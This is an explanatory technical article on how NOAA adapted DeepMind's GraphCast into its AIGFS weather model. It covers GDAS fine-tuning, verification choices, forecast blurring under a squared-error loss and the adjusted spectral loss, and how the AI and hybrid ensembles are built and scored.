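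Switching between two analyses from the same center does much less harm. *WeatherBench 2* (2023), a standard set of tests for AI weather models, compares forecasts started from ERA5 with forecasts started from ECMWF's operational analysis. The scores were very similar, even for Huawei's Pangu-Weather, which nobody had fine-tuned for the change. ECMWF makes both analyses with versions of the same forecasting system, so the problem that NOAA and Canada had to solve is minor for a European center.

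### The GraphCastGFS test versions

NOAA began with the easiest option, running DeepMind's networks unchanged. In *GDAS-Powered Machine Learning Weather Prediction*, Tabas, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared forecasts started from GDAS with forecasts started from ERA5 and HRES analyses, and also proposed training on GDAS data. The test system was called GraphCastGFS. Amazon hosts its output, and its entry in the Registry of Open Data on AWS, *(EXPERIMENTAL) NOAA GraphCast Global Forecast System (GFS) (EXPERIMENTAL)*, lists the changes between versions.

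Version 1 used both of DeepMind's networks, one with 37 levels and one with 13. The only change NOAA made was to convert units so that GDAS values matched the inputs GraphCast requires. For version 2, NOAA dropped the 37-level network because its output took up too much storage and its accuracy was limited. It fine-tuned the 13-level network, which made the forecasts significantly more accurate, according to the Registry of Open Data on AWS. Version 2.1 extended the forecasts from 10 to 16 days, starting with the 06 UTC run on 10 July 2024.

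NOAA detailed the retraining in a March 2025 technical report, NCEP Office Note 521. Tabas and colleagues compare their networks with the GFS but not with unmodified GraphCast, so the report doesn't show how much of the accuracy came from the retraining. In its launch release, reprinted by Carrier Management (2026), NOAA says the extra training improved Google's model but gives no figure for the gain.

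### Two ways to adapt the network

NOAA had little consistent data to train on because the GFS version then in use dated only from March 2021. The developers trained on data from 20 March 2021 to 1 September 2022 and kept the following four months, to 1 January 2023, for validation. At four analyses a day, the training period contains about 2,100 starting times, compared with the roughly 57,000 states DeepMind had trained on.

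Tabas and colleagues produced two networks. Both started from DeepMind's parameters and took GDAS analyses as input, but they differed in their targets, meaning the analyses that count as the right answer during training, and in the number of forecast steps:

| | Fine-tuned version | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|
| Starting parameters | DeepMind's, 13 levels | DeepMind's, 13 levels |
| Inputs | GDAS | GDAS |
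| Targets | GDAS, HRES and ERA5 | GDAS |
| Steps in training | Continued from 12 to 14 | 1 to 12 |
| Longest training forecast | 84 hours | 72 hours |
| Live test forecasts from | 28 April 2024 | 11 September 2024 |

The fine-tuned version continued from where DeepMind had stopped. The developers hoped that two more steps would adapt the network to the new starting conditions and improve its long-range forecasts. For the retrained version, they went back to single six-hour forecasts and lengthened them again, following DeepMind's schedule. Going past 12 steps would have required more computing time. Frolov and colleagues describe the retrained version as "trained on the GDAS from scratch" in one caption, but the Office Note states that it also began with DeepMind's parameters.

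The choice of target affects what the network learns, because GraphCast predicts changes from the current state. In the plateau example, GDAS gives 11 °C and ERA5 gives 10 °C for the same moment. If the real temperature stays constant for the next 12 hours and the target comes from GDAS, the correct prediction for the first step is a change of 0. If the target comes from ERA5, the correct prediction is −1 °C, because the network has to convert GDAS temperatures into ERA5 temperatures as well as forecast the weather. In the second step with the ERA5 target, the latest input is already near 10 °C, so the same parameters have to predict no change.

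Mixed targets complicate this further. If half the training examples require 0 and the other half −1 for the same input, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is −0.5, which matches neither center. It is hard to judge how strongly this affected NOAA's network, because Tabas and colleagues don't report how they divided the training among the three sources. The Registry of Open Data on AWS mentions only ERA5 as the target for version 2 of GraphCastGFS.

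### Four weeks on rented processors

DeepMind had published GraphCast's network and parameters but not its training code, which depended on Google's internal systems, so NOAA wrote its own. The developers rented four Amazon cloud machines, each with eight NVIDIA H100 processors.

Each processor held a complete copy of the network and worked on a different training example, drawn at random. It ran the forecast, measured the loss and calculated how each parameter should change to reduce it. The program then combined the results from all 32 examples, the same batch size DeepMind used, and updated every copy in the same way. When the developers could reserve only two of the four machines, or only one, each processor worked through two or four examples respectively before each update, so the training was slower but otherwise equivalent.

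With so few examples, a network can overfit, meaning it starts to fit peculiarities of the training period that won't recur. The developers guarded against this by stopping each stage of training once the loss had failed to improve for 25 consecutive epochs, or passes through the training data.

The whole procedure took about four weeks, as long as DeepMind's original training. NOAA needs this time only when it retrains the network. Once trained, the network makes a forecast in minutes on a single processor.

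### A year of forecasts

Tabas and colleagues tested both versions on all of 2023, a year not used in either version's additional training. They ran ten-day forecasts starting at 00 and 12 UTC every day, 730 in total, and compared the results with those of the operational GFS.

Both versions had a lower RMSE against GDAS than the GFS did beyond about two days for 10-meter and 200-hectopascal winds, 700-hectopascal humidity, precipitation and 500-hectopascal height. On day ten, the error in 500-hectopascal height was about 10% smaller than the GFS's. Results for North America, the two hemispheres and the tropics were similar to the global results.

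In the first two days, the GFS was better for these fields, by a larger margin over the fine-tuned version than over the retrained one. The two versions differed most clearly in temperature 2 meters above the ground. The fine-tuned version's ACC for this field was noticeably below the GFS's, whereas the retrained version matched the GFS on the first day and beat it afterward.

The long-range gains matter most for planning several days ahead, but the GFS would have given a better forecast of the next day's temperature. This holds only if GDAS is a fair standard for scoring the forecasts.

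### Which analysis counts as the truth

The choice of reference data affected how the fine-tuned version compared with the GFS on 2-meter temperature, 850-hectopascal temperature and sea-level pressure. Against GDAS, its errors were larger than the GFS's for the first four to five days. When Tabas and colleagues scored the same forecasts against ERA5, its errors were smaller than the GFS's after the first day.

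The developers concluded that GDAS and ERA5 differ noticeably in these fields, and that the network's 2-meter temperatures remained closer to ERA5 even after fine-tuning on GDAS. This is unsurprising, because DeepMind had trained the network on 39 years of ERA5 and NOAA then trained it partly on ERA5 targets. But the favorable result comes from an uneven comparison, because the developers scored each model against a reference it resembles, using ERA5 for the network and GDAS, the GFS's own analysis, for the GFS.

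GDAS has its own bias, toward the GFS, because every GDAS analysis contains part of a short GFS forecast. Suppose the true temperature is 20 °C, the short GFS forecast gives 21 °C, and an accurate thermometer reads 20 °C. If the assimilation system gives the forecast and the reading equal weight, the analysis is 20.5 °C. Measured against that analysis, the GFS forecast and an AI forecast of exactly 20 °C both have an error of 0.5 °C, although the GFS forecast is really off by 1 °C. This scoring favors the GFS most at the shortest lead times, where NOAA's networks did worst, so it may explain some of their short-range weakness, though probably not all of it.

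ERA5 is also an imperfect reference for judging forecasts. *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast* (2026) examines the Ethiopian Highlands, where GraphCast's forecasts for 06 UTC were 5 °C colder than ERA5 on 7% of days. The error was in ERA5, but anyone using ERA5 as the reference would have attributed it to GraphCast.

The Office Note scores temperature only against analyses, though thermometer readings, where they exist, would be a better test of temperatures near the ground. Since the launch, Shi, Bentley and colleagues (2026) have reported in *Development of Operational Verification Capability for the NOAA Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast* that AIGFS 1.0 reduced the bias in 2-meter temperature over the contiguous United States.

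### One month of live forecasts

NOAA's second test used the forecasts that both versions made in near-real time from 11 September to 11 October 2024. One month is a small sample, but NCEP's own verification software showed the errors at different heights in more detail.

At long lead times, both versions had smaller height and temperature errors than the GFS through most of the troposphere, the lowest 10 to 15 kilometers of the atmosphere. The fine-tuned version improved most in the Northern Hemisphere, where it cut the typical height error between 300 and 200 hectopascals by more than 9.6 meters. Above the 100-hectopascal level, about 16 kilometers up, both versions did worse than the GFS. Near the ground, below the 850-hectopascal level, their errors in Southern Hemisphere height and Northern Hemisphere temperature were larger than the GFS's at every lead time, although the retrained version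 generally did better there than the fine-tuned one.

The networks also had different biases, meaning errors that persist in one direction. The retrained version was too cold in both hemispheres and the tropics. The fine-tuned version was too cold in the lower atmosphere of the Northern Hemisphere and too warm higher up. In the Southern Hemisphere, it was too warm near the surface and too cold higher up. Post-processing can remove such biases if they stay the same over time.

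The developers could compare the precipitation forecasts with observations. One day ahead, both networks' regional totals were close to the GFS's over the contiguous United States, East Asia, the Indian Ocean and the islands between Asia and Australia. The fine-tuned version followed the observations more closely than the retrained one but tended to produce the least rain of the three models. Five days ahead, both networks' totals were generally closer to the observations than the GFS's were, in the tropics and worldwide. A regional total can be right even if the rain falls in the wrong places, and the forecast maps were smoother than the observations.

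Tabas and colleagues judged that the fine-tuned version improved more on the GFS overall, while the retrained version had smaller errors near the surface. Both versions forecast tropical cyclone tracks more accurately than the GFS, but intensity less accurately.

### Why the networks did worse at short range and high up

The developers offer two explanations for the poor start. They trained the model on long forecasts of 12 to 14 steps, which DeepMind had found can reduce accuracy at short range. Also, less than two years of GDAS data may not be enough for a network to learn how NOAA's analyses differ from ECMWF's.

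Tabas and colleagues attribute the retrained version's better short-range scores to starting its training with single-step forecasts. This is plausible, but the two versions also had different targets. The retrained one learned only from GDAS, so it should score better against GDAS whatever its training schedule. NOAA would need a third network to separate the two effects, with GDAS as its only target and training that continued from step 12.

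Canada's experiment provides some independent evidence on the training schedule, because Subich measured the error after every stage. Single-step training alone cut the one-day error in 500-hectopascal height from 8.5 to 5.4 meters, and training on one-day forecasts cut it to 5.2. Once the network had adapted to the new analysis, training on two-day and three-day forecasts left the one-day error practically unchanged, while the five-day and ten-day errors kept falling. This suggests that NOAA's fine-tuned version was hurt mainly by skipping the short forecasts, though a result for one field and another center's data can't prove it.

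The pressure weighting in GraphCast's loss function explains the weakness above 100 hectopascals. With 13 levels, it gives the 50-hectopascal level about 0.8% of the weight for the upper air and the 100-hectopascal level 1.7%, compared with 16.6% for the 1,000-hectopascal level, so training can leave large errors at the top almost uncorrected. The developers planned to change these weights, and NOAA lists revised weights among the features of AIGFS 1.0.

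The developers suspect that the problems with near-surface temperatures have the same two causes as the poor start, and also stem from the disagreement between GDAS and ERA5. They blame the squared-error loss function for the drop in storm intensity.

### How Canada did it with less computing

Subich adapted GraphCast at Canada's weather service with less computing power. The work used one machine with four NVIDIA A100 processors and needed about 37 processor-days. NOAA used up to 32 faster processors for four weeks, or as much as 900 processor-days, but trained two networks in that time.

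Much of the saving in computation came from the training schedule. Canada trained on forecasts of only 1, 2, 4, 8 and 12 steps, whereas DeepMind had lengthened them one step at a time. More than half of Canada's training examples were single-step forecasts, which take the least computation. The machine didn't have enough memory to trace errors back efficiently through a whole 12-step forecast, so Subich split it into pieces of four and eight steps.

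Subich also made two changes that NOAA at first didn't make or doesn't mention. Stratospheric humidity in the Canadian analysis had a very different mean and variability than in ERA5. Fine-tuning made slow progress while GraphCast rescaled its inputs with ERA5's means and standard deviations, so he recalculated them from Canadian data. He then replaced the pressure-based weights in the loss function. He altered the starting state one level at a time, measured how much the day-five forecast changed, and gave more weight to the levels with more influence.

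In tests on 2023, the Canadian network had a lower error than Canada's physics-based model throughout the troposphere at every lead time from one to ten days. For 500-hectopascal height, the error was 12% smaller on day one, 15% smaller on day five and 9% smaller on day ten. The ten-day gain is about the same as NOAA's, but NOAA's networks were less accurate than the GFS over the first two days. The results aren't strictly comparable, because the physics-based models differ and Canada started from the 37-level network. Canada also had about two and a half years of training data, while NOAA had a year and a half.

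Even two and a half years of training data may be too little. As a check, Subich applied the same training schedule to ERA5 data from the same period, so that only the recent weather was new. In tests on 2023, the resulting network's error was 9% smaller than the original's on day one but 9% larger by day ten. Its scores were also better within the training period than after it. Subich reads this as moderate overfitting. GraphCast has fewer parameters than there are values in a single state of the atmosphere, which should make it hard for the network to memorize its examples but evidently doesn't rule out overfitting.

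### What went into AIGFS

When the Project EAGLE demonstrations began in May 2025, the single forecast ran on the retrained network, according to Frolov and colleagues. The ensemble ran on the fine-tuned network, using parameters the developers had saved at different points in training.

By the launch in December, NOAA seems to have switched to the fine-tuned version for its single forecast. Wang and colleagues describe AIGFS as fine-tuned on a combination of NOAA's analyses, ERA5 and HRES, and NOAA lists the same three sources of targets for version 1.0. Neither explains the switch. NOAA probably chose the fine-tuned version because it had the larger overall improvement, but that version also had bigger errors near the surface, so the 2023 scores don't show which version was the better choice.

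The July 2026 upgrade, AIGFS 1.1, addressed one of the suspected weaknesses. The National Weather Service reports that the model was fine-tuned on four years of GDAS analyses, with training forecasts of up to 72 hours.

NOAA is also testing a model that doesn't start from GraphCast. EPIC's *global-EAGLE* describes a prototype with a different kind of neural network, trained on eight years of GFS data from February 2015 to January 2023. Its grid is much coarser, at one degree, or about 110 kilometers. The longer record is also less consistent, because it spans the GFS upgrades of 2019 and 2021.

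## Why AI forecasts blur, and how the July 2026 upgrade addresses it

An AI forecast for tomorrow usually looks like a real weather map. By day five or ten, the large highs and lows may still be in the right places, but bands of heavy rain fade into wide areas of light rain, and storms lose much of their peak wind. This blurring comes largely from the squared-error loss function that DeepMind used to train GraphCast and NOAA used to adapt it. NOAA replaced that function in its upgrade to AIGFS 1.1.

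### The double penalty

Suppose a storm drops 10 millimeters of rain on one grid cell and none on the cells around it, and a model forecasts the right amount one cell too far east. Its squared error is 10² in the cell where rain fell and 10² in the cell where the model forecast it, or 200 in total. A forecast of no rain anywhere has a squared error of 100, half as much, even though it missed the storm altogether.

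Meteorologists call this the double penalty. Before AI models, they knew it mostly as a nuisance when comparing models with different grids, because a finer grid gives a model more chances to put a real feature in the wrong cell. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* why it does more harm in machine learning. Training adjusts the network to lower this score, and when a storm's position is uncertain, spreading the storm out lowers it.

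If the rain is equally likely to fall on either of two cells, a forecast of 5 millimeters in each has an error of 5² + 5² = 50 whichever cell gets the rain. Guessing one cell gives an error of 0 half the time and 200 the other half, an average of 100. With more possible cells, the best forecast becomes flatter:

| Equally likely cells | Best forecast for each cell | Its expected squared error | Expected squared error of guessing one cell |
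|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 mm | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 mm | 50 | 100 |
| 5 | 2 mm | 80 | 160 |
| 10 | 1 mm | 90 | 180 |

The total stays at 10 millimeters in every row, which is how a model can get a region's total rainfall right while making its heaviest rain far too light. The spread-out forecast averages all the possible outcomes, much like an ensemble mean. As lead time increases, the rain could plausibly fall in more places, and the average looks less and less like any weather that could occur.

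Subich and colleagues put the same point in a general form. Let s be the strength of the forecast's variations relative to the real ones, and ρ the correlation between the two. The expected squared error, in units of the real variance, is then:

error = s² + 1 − 2sρ

This error is smallest when s equals ρ. If the correlation is 0.6, a forecast with 60% of the real strength has an error of 0.64, while a forecast at full strength has an error of 0.80. By this measure, only a perfect forecast should have full strength.

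### Why longer training forecasts add to the blur

DeepMind lengthened GraphCast's training forecasts to 12 steps, or three days, which made the blurring worse. The position of a rain band is fairly certain six hours ahead but much less certain three days ahead, and training on third-day errors pushes the parameters toward smoother output. GraphCast uses the same parameters at every step, so it smooths the earlier steps too. Each smoothed map also becomes the input for the next step.

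Subich and colleagues observed this while training a coarser, one-degree version of GraphCast. They tracked features about 400 kilometers across in the temperature field at 850 hectopascals. Early in training, the network smoothed these features away because it learned to flatten them faster than it learned to predict them. The features partly recovered as the predictions improved. Throughout, their strength stayed close to their correlation with the analysis, as the formula implies. Smoothing at longer lead times increased when the team lengthened the training forecasts from 1 step to 12.

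NOAA's fine-tuned version went further, to 14 steps. Tabas and colleagues found that it had larger errors in cyclone intensity than the retrained version, which stopped at 12. This fits the explanation, although the two versions were also trained on different targets.

### Where the blur shows

In NOAA's test forecasts from the fall of 2024, the rainfall maps were smoother than both the observations and the GFS, especially at long lead times. Wind forecasts are also affected. When Subich and colleagues compared five-day forecasts by the 13-level GraphCast with readings from North American weather stations, the forecast winds were too weak at all speeds, from light to strong, particularly in summer.

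Part of that weakness was already in the training data. In the winter of 2022, the strongest 2% of measured winds exceeded about 11.5 meters a second, while the strongest 2% in the HRES analysis exceeded about 10. A network trained on analyses can't learn the missing peaks from them, whatever its loss function.

Temperature near the ground hardly blurs because it depends strongly on elevation, which GraphCast receives as a fixed input at every step. Mountains and valleys therefore stay sharp on a ten-day temperature map. Tropical cyclones blur a lot because they are small, intense and hard to place exactly. As recently as August 2026, *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) described AI models' persistent tendency to underestimate storm strength.

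### Measuring blur with waves on the globe

Researchers measure blurring by separating large weather features from small ones. Any map of the globe is a sum of waves of different lengths, as a sound is a sum of tones. These waves are called spherical harmonics. Each has a total wavenumber k, roughly the number of waves that fit around the Earth, so its wavelength is about 40,000 kilometers divided by k. Waves with k = 10 are about 4,000 kilometers long, the scale of large troughs and ridges. Waves with k = 100 are about 400 kilometers long, closer to the size of a hurricane.

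For each k there are 2k + 1 wave patterns with different arrangements of crests and troughs. The power at that scale is the sum of their squared strengths, and a power spectrum plots power against k. Rotating the whole map around the Earth's axis doesn't change the spectrum, because every feature keeps its size and strength. If the storms flatten, the spectrum loses power at high k. A spectrum therefore reveals blurring even when every storm is in the wrong place.

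Subich and colleagues found that the 13-level GraphCast noticeably smoothed small features in its first six-hour step. Its five-day forecasts were missing a quarter of the real power at a wavelength of 1,250 kilometers (wavenumber 32), which the researchers call the forecast's effective resolution. The 25% threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and physics-based models also have an effective resolution coarser than their grid, but 1,250 kilometers is about 45 times the 28-kilometer grid spacing.

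### Scoring strength apart from position

Spherical harmonics have a convenient property: the squared error over the whole map equals the sum of the squared errors of the individual waves. Subich and colleagues used it to split the ordinary loss at each scale into an error of strength and an error of position:

MSE = Σ_k [ (√P_f − √P_o)² + 2 × √(P_f × P_o) × (1 − C) ]

P_f is the power of the forecast at scale k, and P_o is the power of the analysis. C is the coherence, the correlation between forecast and analysis at that scale alone. It is 1 if their waves line up perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The first term measures the error in strength. The second measures misplacement, but it also contains the forecast's power, so a network can reduce the penalty for misplaced storms by making all its storms weaker.

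The modified loss, which they call the adjusted mean squared error (AMSE), changes one factor:

AMSE = Σ_k [ (√P_f − √P_o)² + 2 × max(P_f, P_o) × (1 − C) ]

The larger of the two powers now multiplies the position error, so weakening the forecast below the real strength no longer reduces it. Suppose the waves at some scale have a real strength of 10, meaning a power of 100, and the forecast has a coherence of 0.5:

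| Strength of the forecast | Ordinary squared error | Adjusted squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75 | 125 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 12 | 124 | 148 |

The adjusted loss is lowest when the forecast has the correct strength, rather than half strength as with the ordinary loss. Once the strength is correct, a network can lower the adjusted loss further only by placing features more accurately, which raises the coherence. The adjustment has to work separately at each scale, because if it used only the map's total power, a network could make up for missing small features by exaggerating large ones.

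To test the new loss, Subich and colleagues fine-tuned the same 13-level network that NOAA had started from. They trained it on HRES analyses from 2016 to 2021, using about 26 processor-days. In forecasts for 2022, the effective resolution improved from 1,250 to 160 kilometers. As a control, they repeated the procedure with the ordinary loss, and those forecasts stayed blurred, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the gain.

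Unlike the old limit, the limit of 160 kilometers comes from noise that the network adds. In long forecasts, waves shorter than that had more power than in the analysis. A version trained only on single steps had excess power in waves as long as 450 kilometers and made less accurate forecasts. Training on 12 steps worsens blurring under the ordinary loss, but under the new loss it evidently limits this noise, while slightly smoothing intermediate scales.

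Rainfall benefited least. In an ensemble test, the new loss improved rainfall scores only slightly at long lead times and made them worse at short ones. Subich and colleagues attribute this to rain falling in small patches and never being negative, which makes it hard to describe as a sum of smooth waves with crests and troughs.

Britain's Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute independently tested the spherical harmonic loss in a network similar to GraphCast on a one-degree grid. In *FastNet*, Dunstan, Strickson and colleagues (2025) also found that the loss preserved much more of the power at small scales. However, they had to add extra weights because the loss otherwise gave too much importance to humidity and north-south wind and too little to temperature and geopotential.

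The new loss also didn't remove a faint honeycomb pattern in FastNet's pressure fields, which matched the model's internal mesh of triangles and grew stronger with lead time. The pattern nearly disappeared when the researchers also scored how steeply each field changed from place to place. GraphCast has the same type of mesh, so AIGFS could have a similar flaw, though NOAA hasn't reported one.

### What NOAA changed in AIGFS 1.1

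The National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-68* (2026) lists the new loss function, a different treatment of wind, more training data and a revised training schedule, but gives no formula for the loss. A week before the upgrade, NOAA's Linlin Cui and colleagues presented their work on stronger cyclones in AIGFS at a workshop for model developers. Their abstract, in NOAA's *Participant Welcome Packet* (2026), calls the function "adjusted MSE (AMSE)" and says it matches the forecast's power spectrum to that of the training data.

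The name and the description both fit the function that Subich and colleagues developed, so NOAA very probably uses it or a close variant. The British researchers found they had to adjust the weights for different variables and scales, and the weights NOAA uses remain unknown.

The change to the wind addresses another way squared error weakens a forecast. GraphCast represents wind as an eastward and a northward component. Suppose the wind will certainly blow at 20 meters a second, but is equally likely to come from the southwest or the northwest. The eastward component is 14.1 in both cases, and the northward component is either +14.1 or −14.1. Forecasting 14.1 and 0 minimizes the expected squared error, but this gives a west wind of 14.1 meters a second, which is almost 30% too weak.

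Scoring speed and direction separately exposes this error. Dunstan and colleagues calculated the speed from the two wind components, then divided the components by the speed to get the direction alone. They gave speed five times the weight of a component. The forecast speeds moved closer to the real ones, but the strongest winds were still too weak. In six-hour forecasts of strong surface winds, the direction became less accurate, which the researchers put down to the heavy weight on speed. The National Weather Service doesn't say what weights NOAA chose.

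The four years of GDAS analyses, up from about a year and a half, should help most in the first days of a forecast, when NOAA's earlier networks did worse than the GFS. They would do little by themselves to reduce blurring, because the added data do not make a storm's position next week any more certain.

The National Weather Service describes the last change as training "autoregressively to a 72-forecast lead time", leaving out the unit. It must be hours, because 72 six-hour steps would be 18 days, longer than the forecasts AIGFS makes, while 72 hours is 12 steps, the same as in DeepMind's training. The fine-tuned version that apparently became AIGFS 1.0 had trained on forecasts of up to 84 hours, so the maximum has gone down. The forecast length at which training began may matter more. If NOAA started again with single steps, as Subich and colleagues recommend, short-range forecasts should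 improve, but NOAA hasn't published the training schedule.

The National Weather Service credits the combined changes with better forecasts of cyclone intensity and rainfall and less blurring at long lead times. Cui and colleagues report a smaller bias in cyclone intensity than in version 1, and better headline scores for most variables and measures. Neither source gives figures for these claims or separates the effect of the loss from that of the extra data. Figures matter most for rainfall, where the published test of the loss had its worst results. NOAA may have avoided the problem by changing the weights, or the additional GDAS data may have helped.

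The developers were still evaluating the upgrade when it went live, and the scores that NOAA (2026) presented at the workshop were for version 1.0. Readers can look for a change on the verification websites that the National Weather Service opened in June, but comparing the months before and after 27 July would mix the effect of the upgrade with that of the season. A fair test would run both versions on the same dates.

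### Which version introduced the new loss

NOAA's records conflict on when it introduced the new loss function. According to the December 2025 entry in Project EAGLE's change log, AIGFS 1.0 had a "spectral harmonic loss function" and revised weights for the pressure levels, which made hurricane intensity forecasts comparable to the GFS's. But according to the July 2026 service notice, version 1.1 replaced the squared-error loss.

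The notice is more likely to be correct than the log. Cui and colleagues present the adjusted loss as an improvement over version 1, which would make no sense if version 1 already had it. NOAA also acknowledged in its launch release that version 1.0 forecast hurricane intensity less well than the GFS, which contradicts the log. The developers may have described a version they were still testing as if it were in operation, or added the later change to the wrong entry.

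The revised pressure weights are therefore also in doubt, because they appear under version 1.0 only in the log and don't appear anywhere in the notice.

### What a sharper forecast costs

Removing the blur raises RMSE. A full-strength forecast has an expected RMSE √(2 / (1 + ρ)) times that of an ideally smoothed one, where ρ is the correlation between forecast and observations at a given scale. The increase is 2.6% when the correlation is 0.9, 12% when it is 0.6, and 41% for features the model can't predict at all. Removing the blur also lowers the ACC, because misplaced details add variation to the forecast that doesn't match the observations.

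RMSE over a whole map rises much less than the worst of these figures, because most of the power is in the long waves, which models predict well for many days. Dunstan and colleagues found that it rose by only a few percent. When they also scored the steepness of each field, the RMSE was very close to the blurred model's, so the trade-off is less strict in practice than the formula suggests.

Averaging several forecasts also removes most of the error that sharpening adds. Subich and colleagues grouped nine forecasts for the same moment, started 12 hours apart. The new loss hardly changed the RMSE of the group's mean, because misplaced details in the separate forecasts largely cancel. The sharper forecasts also beat the original network's for most variables and lead times on the continuous ranked probability score, which measures how well the whole group of forecasts matches what happened.

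Yet the sharpest network did not always score best. Subich and colleagues trained another network to minimize absolute error, which penalizes large misses less heavily than squared error does. Its forecasts remained fairly blurred, but it had the best probability score in eight of 12 comparisons (four variables at three lead times). The network trained with the adjusted loss scored best in the other four. A center that cared only about such scores might well choose the simpler method, but NOAA had a particular reason not to, because the hurricanes in its forecasts were too weak.

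The improved headline scores for AIGFS suggest that the upgrade did little harm to overall accuracy, though the larger training set may have offset a loss elsewhere. Forecasters will also have to read the maps differently. In a blurred forecast, a storm that had faded by day eight often had an uncertain position. AIGFS 1.1 should show such a storm closer to its full strength, but possibly hundreds of kilometers from where it will be, and a single sharp map doesn't show that uncertainty.

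## How the AI and hybrid ensembles work

An ensemble can show uncertainty that a single AIGFS map does not. GraphCast always gives the same forecast from the same starting states and parameters, so NOAA varies both the starting states and the parameters to get 31 different forecasts for AIGEFS.

### Thirty-one forecasts from one network

The starting states come from GEFS, the physics-based ensemble. NOAA keeps a set of slightly different short forecasts running and corrects each one with the latest observations, a technique called an ensemble Kalman filter. The corrected states differ more where observations are sparse, so their differences are a fair sample of the errors the analysis may contain. GEFS uses these differences to make 30 altered versions of the analysis, and adds a control member that starts from the unaltered analysis.

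AIGEFS starts from the same 31 states, according to Wang and colleagues, but also varies the network. While fine-tuning GraphCast on NOAA's data, the developers saved its parameters, or weights, at different stages and kept 30 sets. *Understanding Similarities and Differences* (2025), a NOAA study of the test version, MLGEFS, reports that each of the 30 members combines one altered start with its own set of weights, while the control combines the unaltered start with the standard weights.

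The saved networks have the same architecture and learned from the same data, but each computes a slightly different change for the next six hours, and these differences add up over 64 steps. GEFS gets a similar effect from stochastic physics, which randomly varies the influence of its approximate formulas while a forecast runs.

GEFS draws new variations each time, so no member has a lasting advantage. An AIGEFS member, however, keeps the same weights at every step of every forecast, so a member whose weights tend to make its forecasts too cold will be too cold day after day.

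CW3E, a weather research center at the University of California San Diego, describes an ensemble that runs each of six altered sets of starting conditions through each of 90 networks, for 540 members. Running every combination lets researchers separate the effect of the starting conditions from that of the network. NOAA pairs each set of starting conditions with a different network, which mixes the two effects but gives its ensemble the same number of members as GEFS.

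### Why altered starts were not enough

NOAA's developers tested an ensemble that varied only the starting states, and its members stayed too close together. The European center has the same problem. Polichtchouk, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging*, say that networks trained to minimize squared error are well known to produce too little spread, even for the largest weather features.

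The cause is the same averaging that blurs single forecasts. The members show how the average outcome changes from one starting state to another, but leave out the range of outcomes around each average. In terms of variance, the square of the spread:

total variance = variance of the averages + average of the variances

In a simple example, a forecast has two equally likely starts. Next week's temperature will be either 8 or 12 °C from start A and either 12 or 16 °C from start B, with both outcomes equally likely in each case. The four outcomes have a variance of 8, or a spread of 2.8 °C. An ideal network trained to minimize squared error forecasts the average for each start, 10 °C from A and 14 °C from B, which gives a variance of 4, or a spread of 2 °C. Adding more starts of the same kind would not restore the missing half of the variance.

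Small differences may also grow too slowly in an AI model. Selz and Craig (2023) suggested that AI models are less chaotic than physics-based ones, and the MLGEFS study's results mostly support this. In most cases, the members' accuracy ranking changed from place to place less often in MLGEFS than in GEFS, particularly early in the forecast.

Varying the weights widens the ensemble, but the added spread reflects disagreement among 30 similar networks rather than uncertainty in the weather. The training method does not tie the size of that disagreement to the size of the forecast error. Changing the loss function can also improve an ensemble's spread, as it did when Subich and colleagues fine-tuned GraphCast with their adjusted loss, which keeps storms closer to full strength.

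### Scoring a range of forecasts

An ensemble has to be accurate and also give a realistic idea of its own uncertainty, so it needs more than RMSE and ACC. The spread at one place is the standard deviation of the members:

spread = √[ (1/M) × Σ (x_m − x̄)² ]

M is the number of members, x_m is the forecast of one member, and x̄ is the ensemble mean. If five members forecast 8, 10, 11, 12 and 14 °C, the mean is 11 °C. The squared differences from it are 9, 1, 0, 1 and 9, which average 4, so the spread is 2 °C.

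The spread-error ratio compares this with the error that the mean turns out to have:

spread-error ratio = average spread / RMSE of the ensemble mean

The ratio is meaningful only over many forecasts, because the mean may be right by luck on a single day. If the spread averages 2 °C over a season and the RMSE of the mean is 2.5 °C, the ratio is 0.8 and the ensemble is overconfident. A ratio above 1 means it is underconfident. Even a perfect ensemble of 31 members would have a ratio of about 0.97 by this formula, because the mean of 31 forecasts differs slightly from the mean of all possible forecasts.

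A good ratio can still go with a useless forecast. An ensemble made of the temperatures on the same date in 31 past years would have about the right spread, but no information about this year. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) covers accuracy and spread in one number:

CRPS = (1/M) × Σ_m |x_m − o| − (1/(2M²)) × Σ_m Σ_n |x_m − x_n|

Here o is the observed value. The first term is the average distance from the members to the observation. The second term gives credit for the distance between members. Lower scores are better, and for a single forecast the CRPS is simply the size of the error. If the actual temperature in the example is 13 °C, the original ensemble beats both a narrower and a wider one with the same mean:

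| Members (°C) | Average distance to the observation | Credit for spread | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11, 11, 11, 11, 11 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 8, 10, 11, 12, 14 | 2.40 | 1.12 | 1.28 |
| 2, 8, 11, 14, 20 | 5.20 | 3.36 | 1.84 |

Centers often convert the CRPS into a skill score, the CRPSS, which is one minus the ratio of the forecast's CRPS to that of a reference forecast. If the reference scores 3.2 and the ensemble 1.28, the skill is 1 − 1.28/3.2 = 0.6. A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and one that scores the same as the reference has a skill of 0.

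### Pooling the two ensembles

HGEFS gives all its members equal weight. The mean of the 62 lies halfway between the means of the two ensembles, so its error is the average of their errors. If both means have the same error variance σ², and r is the correlation between their errors, then:

error variance of the pooled mean = σ² × (1 + r) / 2

With r = 0.6, the variance falls to 80% of its former value, so RMSE, which is its square root, falls by about 11%. The gain disappears as r approaches 1 because errors shared by both ensembles do not cancel.

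Pooling can also help when one ensemble is somewhat worse than the other, up to a limit that depends on r:

| Error correlation r | Cut in RMSE if both are equally good | Largest excess error of the weaker ensemble before pooling does harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 2.5% | 5% |
| 0.6 | 11% | 23% |
| 0.3 | 19% | 46% |

AIGEFS and GEFS start from the same states, including any errors in them, so their forecast errors are likely to be most alike in the first days. The forecasts have more time to diverge later, and there is little reason to expect the same errors from both, because AIGEFS blurs its forecasts and has no equations for clouds, while GEFS depends on approximate formulas for them.

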